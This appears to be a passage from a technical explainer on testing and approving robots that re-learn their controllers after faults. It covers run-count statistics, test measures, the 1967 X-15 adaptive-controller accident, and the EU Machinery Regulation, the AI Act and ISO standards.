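Comparisons need more runs than most researchers use. Suppose the re-learning robot recovers in 90% of runs and the fixed controller in 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

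7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² = 196

runs with each controller. Many of the experiments described earlier had three to ten, which is enough to detect only much larger differences.

### What to measure

The tester should measure performance from outside the robot, for example as metres covered in a minute, because the robot's own estimate of its performance can drift as it learns.

| Measure | Definition | Mistake to avoid |
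|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the fault to the first alarm | Leaving out runs in which no alarm sounded |
| False alarms per hour | Alarms on a healthy robot, divided by hours of healthy running | Testing on one smooth floor only |
| Time to recover | Time until performance reaches 90% of the controller trained from scratch, and stays there for ten minutes | Counting one lucky minute as recovery |
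| Early performance | Average over the first ten minutes after the fault | Averaging over the whole run, which hides the falls |
| Late performance | Average over the last ten minutes of the run | Ending the run before a slow decline appears |
| Damage while learning | Falls, hard contacts, human rescues and limiter interventions per recovery | Counting only the failures that ended a run |
| Skill kept after repair | Performance in the first ten minutes after the repair, divided by performance before the fault | Letting the robot practise first |

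Testers should report the share of runs in which the robot recovered alongside the recovery time. Suppose robot A recovers in five minutes every time, while robot B recovers in two minutes in six runs out of ten and never recovers in the rest. An average over successful runs alone would make B look better.

Counting interventions by the limiter, the separate program that cuts back dangerous commands, helps testers judge a new version because interventions are far more common than accidents. Two falls in a week of testing are too few to show much, but a rise from 20 interventions an hour to 200 is hard to miss. The robot may only be trying faster movements, so somebody still has to look at the recordings.

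### How many clean runs are enough

Call a run clean if the robot neither endangers anyone, nor damages itself further, nor gets stuck. If the chance of a failure is p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For 300 runs,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

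or about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.

| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At 20 minutes each, 300 runs take 100 hours. A single failure in those runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes about 473 runs in total. If the developer fixes the cause of the failure, the count restarts from zero because the earlier runs tested a different version of the robot.

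The shortcut also applies to hours of operation. To show with the same confidence that a detector averages less than one false alarm per eight-hour shift, the tester needs 24 hours of healthy running without a false alarm.

The bound applies only to the kinds of run the tester sampled, so repeating a few faults many times can make the robot seem more reliable than it is. After 30 clean runs of each of ten faults, the tester knows a lot about those ten. But if the ten were a random sample of everything that can go wrong, up to 26% of other faults might still make the robot fail every time. Testing 300 different faults once each would give much better evidence.

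Testing alone also can't show that a robot has the reliability expected of safety functions, such as the stop that operates when a person comes too close. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for these functions, grades them by dangerous failures per hour, and one common grade allows fewer than one in a million hours. Proving that by running the robot would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the known reliability of the components and how they are connected. Nobody has an equivalent method for a neural network that is still changing.

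### The X-15 accident

Even a perfect test record applies only to the robot as it was when tested. A single recovery as long as the simulated rover's replaces the controller that completed the 300 clean runs. With the new controller, the robot may walk well on the damaged leg but take twice as long to stop.

An aircraft accident in 1967 showed that a controller can become dangerous by adjusting only a few numbers. The aircraft was the third X-15, a rocket-powered research plane, and its MH-96 flight controller set its own gain. Gain is how far the controller moves the control surfaces in response to a given error. In thin air the surfaces have little effect, so the gain has to be high, but in thick air the same gain makes the aircraft swing too far. The MH-96 raised the gain until it detected a small oscillation and then lowered it, so engineers didn't have to set the gain for every flight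 condition.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls as pilot Michael Adams was climbing. The aircraft drifted off its heading near the top of its flight, about 81 km up. Adams probably misread an instrument, turned the aircraft further off course and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. He came out of the spin at about 36 km, diving steeply but with a reasonable chance of pulling out. Then the MH-96 began a sustained oscillation, which prevented it from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently and broke apart at about 19 km, killing Adams.

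The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, the misread display and possible vertigo, and it attributed the break-up to the adaptive controller. This aircraft had made 64 earlier flights without such a failure. Even if all 64 had resembled the accident flight, they would have put an upper bound of only about 4.6% on the failure rate per flight. Engineers also knew very little about how an X-15 behaved in a spin at that speed.

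The equivalent test for a robot is to add a second problem while it is still recovering from the first. The tester could push a robot that is learning to limp, or freeze one of its sensors. This tests whether adaptation that works well from a normal starting point may fail when the robot starts in a bad state.

### Three ways to approve a changing controller

An assessor can approve the learning procedure instead of a particular controller. The approval covers which networks may change, what data they may train on, which limits always apply, what checks a new version must pass and when the software must return to the old one. The 300 clean runs must be 300 complete recoveries from different faults, each followed by a test of the resulting controller. This approach could cover even a robot that, out of anyone's reach, has to re-learn a skill people's safety depends on, such as keeping its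 balance.

But it is the hardest of the three to support with evidence, because the risk accumulates with each recovery. If each recovery has a 1% chance of a dangerous result, the chance of at least one dangerous result over fifty recoveries is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. To bring that below 5%, the risk per recovery must be about 0.1%. Demonstrating this takes 3,000 recoveries without a dangerous result, most of which would have to be in simulation.

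Freezing each new version is easier to justify. The robot learns on a copy of its controller, the software numbers every version, and a version takes control only after it has passed a fixed set of tests. With two-minute tests, 300 runs take ten hours, which is practical overnight in a warehouse but not in a collapsed building. Thirty runs take only an hour, but even if all of them succeed, the true failure rate could still be almost one in ten.

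A version number can be misleading when a robot adapts from memory. LocoFormer's weights never change, so the approved version is still in use even though the robot may walk quite differently a few seconds after a fault. The tester has to treat the memory as part of the controller and test the controller after many different histories, including a long period of standing still and a fault that has just cleared.

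The easiest approach is to keep learning out of the safety functions. The learned policy chooses the movements, while separate fixed software detects people, limits speed and force, and stops the machine. Re-learning can make the robot slow or useless, but the evidence that the stop works remains valid if the fault hasn't damaged the brakes or sensors used for stopping and the stopping distance was calculated for the worst movement the speed and force limits allow.

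This works well for a tracked or wheeled robot, which is usually safe once it stops. A 68 kg walking robot falls over if its motors lose power, so the learned gait that keeps it balanced also helps keep people safe. Makers of large walking robots will probably have to combine a frozen fallback for sitting down safely with one of the other two approaches.

### The rules in the European Union

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 directive on machine safety. Some notices, including Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026), still give the original date of 14 January, which an official correction changed. The Regulation excludes machines specially designed for military or police use, or for temporary research in laboratories, so it covers a robot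 built for firefighters.

The Regulation has one category for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to carry out a safety function, and another for machines with such systems built in. For both, a notified body (an independent assessor authorised by a government) must check the learned system. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that its involvement is obligatory. A learned gait with no safety function falls outside both categories, which is a strong practical reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions.

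The Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. Intertek suggests that the term covers any trained model, even one that stopped learning before it left the factory. That reading would extend the rules to frozen policies that carry out safety functions. It would also create more work for testing companies such as Intertek, and the wording allows a narrower reading.

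Several of the Regulation's detailed requirements bear directly on re-learning:

- The maker's risk assessment has to include hazards that are foreseeable from the way the machine is meant to evolve.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even in a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
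- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- The machine must log the versions of safety software uploaded to it for five years after each upload, and keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year.

These requirements are hard to apply to a robot that explores. The maker of a rescue robot would have to define its movement space broadly enough to include unmapped side passages. It is also unclear whether a robot without a radio link can meet the requirement for correction at all times through rules stored on board. Logging is easier, since fifty versions of a 40-megabyte network take up 2 gigabytes. However, the text refers to software "uploaded" to the machine and may not be meant to cover updates that the robot makes itself.

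Anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes responsible as the manufacturer. The Regulation defines a substantial modification as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to require new protective measures. Re-learning that the manufacturer planned for should therefore not count. The definition fits better if a robot learns something dangerous that nobody planned, but it is unclear from the text who made the modification in that case.

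### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, has a more explicit rule on systems that keep learning. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the first assessment must also have covered those changes.

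The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires makers of learning systems to reduce feedback loops, in which a system's possibly biased outputs influence its later inputs. A robot that keeps avoiding a ramp it has wrongly recorded as impassable is arguably in such a loop.

Articles 15 and 43 of the AI Act will not apply directly to machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. The Commission must write the requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, through acts that apply by 2 August 2028. The provisions to be carried over include Article 15 and the rules on monitoring products after sale, but not Article 43. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what those acts contain.

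For robots, the rule on pre-determined changes is a useful model but does not bind anyone. It also fits re-exploration imperfectly, because a maker can specify the learning procedure and its limits in advance but can't describe the gait a robot will find after an unforeseen collision. A strict assessor could insist on a list of the changes themselves. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* shows that medical device makers are similarly unsure when a device that keeps learning needs a new assessment.

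The July amendment also lets EU countries permit real-world trials of AI in machinery before sale. The maker has to agree a test plan with the national authority, which could be built around the fault list and measures above.

### Standards for industrial and mobile robots

A maker who follows a harmonised standard officially listed by the Commission can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026 the Machinery Expert Group was still waiting for the Commission's first decision listing standards under the new Regulation, and in August EUROGIP reported that none yet dealt with AI. Until some do, makers may rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards, once those exist. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing risk assessments on current technical standards and taking the state of science into account.

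Assessors have a little more guidance in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), which include a sheet on the two self-evolving categories. The Commission's guide to the Regulation was due in the last quarter of 2026, and IBF Solutions points to draft chapters that may still change.

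The main robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and concentrate on safety functions:

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | Machines in general, nothing specific to learning | Applies until 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Independent checks of learned safety functions, limits on learning, logs | Main requirements apply from 20 January 2027 |
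| AI requirements for machines | AI Act duties carried over | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robot arms and the cells they work in | Revised in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks, including mobile warehouse robots | Revised in 2023 |
| ISO 13849-1 | Reliability of safety functions | Revised in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance on AI in safety functions | Published in 2024, not a set of requirements |

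None of these standards contains a test for a controller that changes in service. ISO 10218 also excludes underwater and military robots, and ISO 3691-4 was written for industrial trucks, so neither fits a rescue robot well. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively. It will matter most to makers of walking robots.

A tracked robot could go through approval in early 2027 much like any other machine if learning cannot change its stop function or speed limits. If a walking robot relies on a learned gait to avoid falling on people, its maker should expect a notified body to ask for evidence that no standard yet describes. The 300 recoveries would be sensible evidence to start with.
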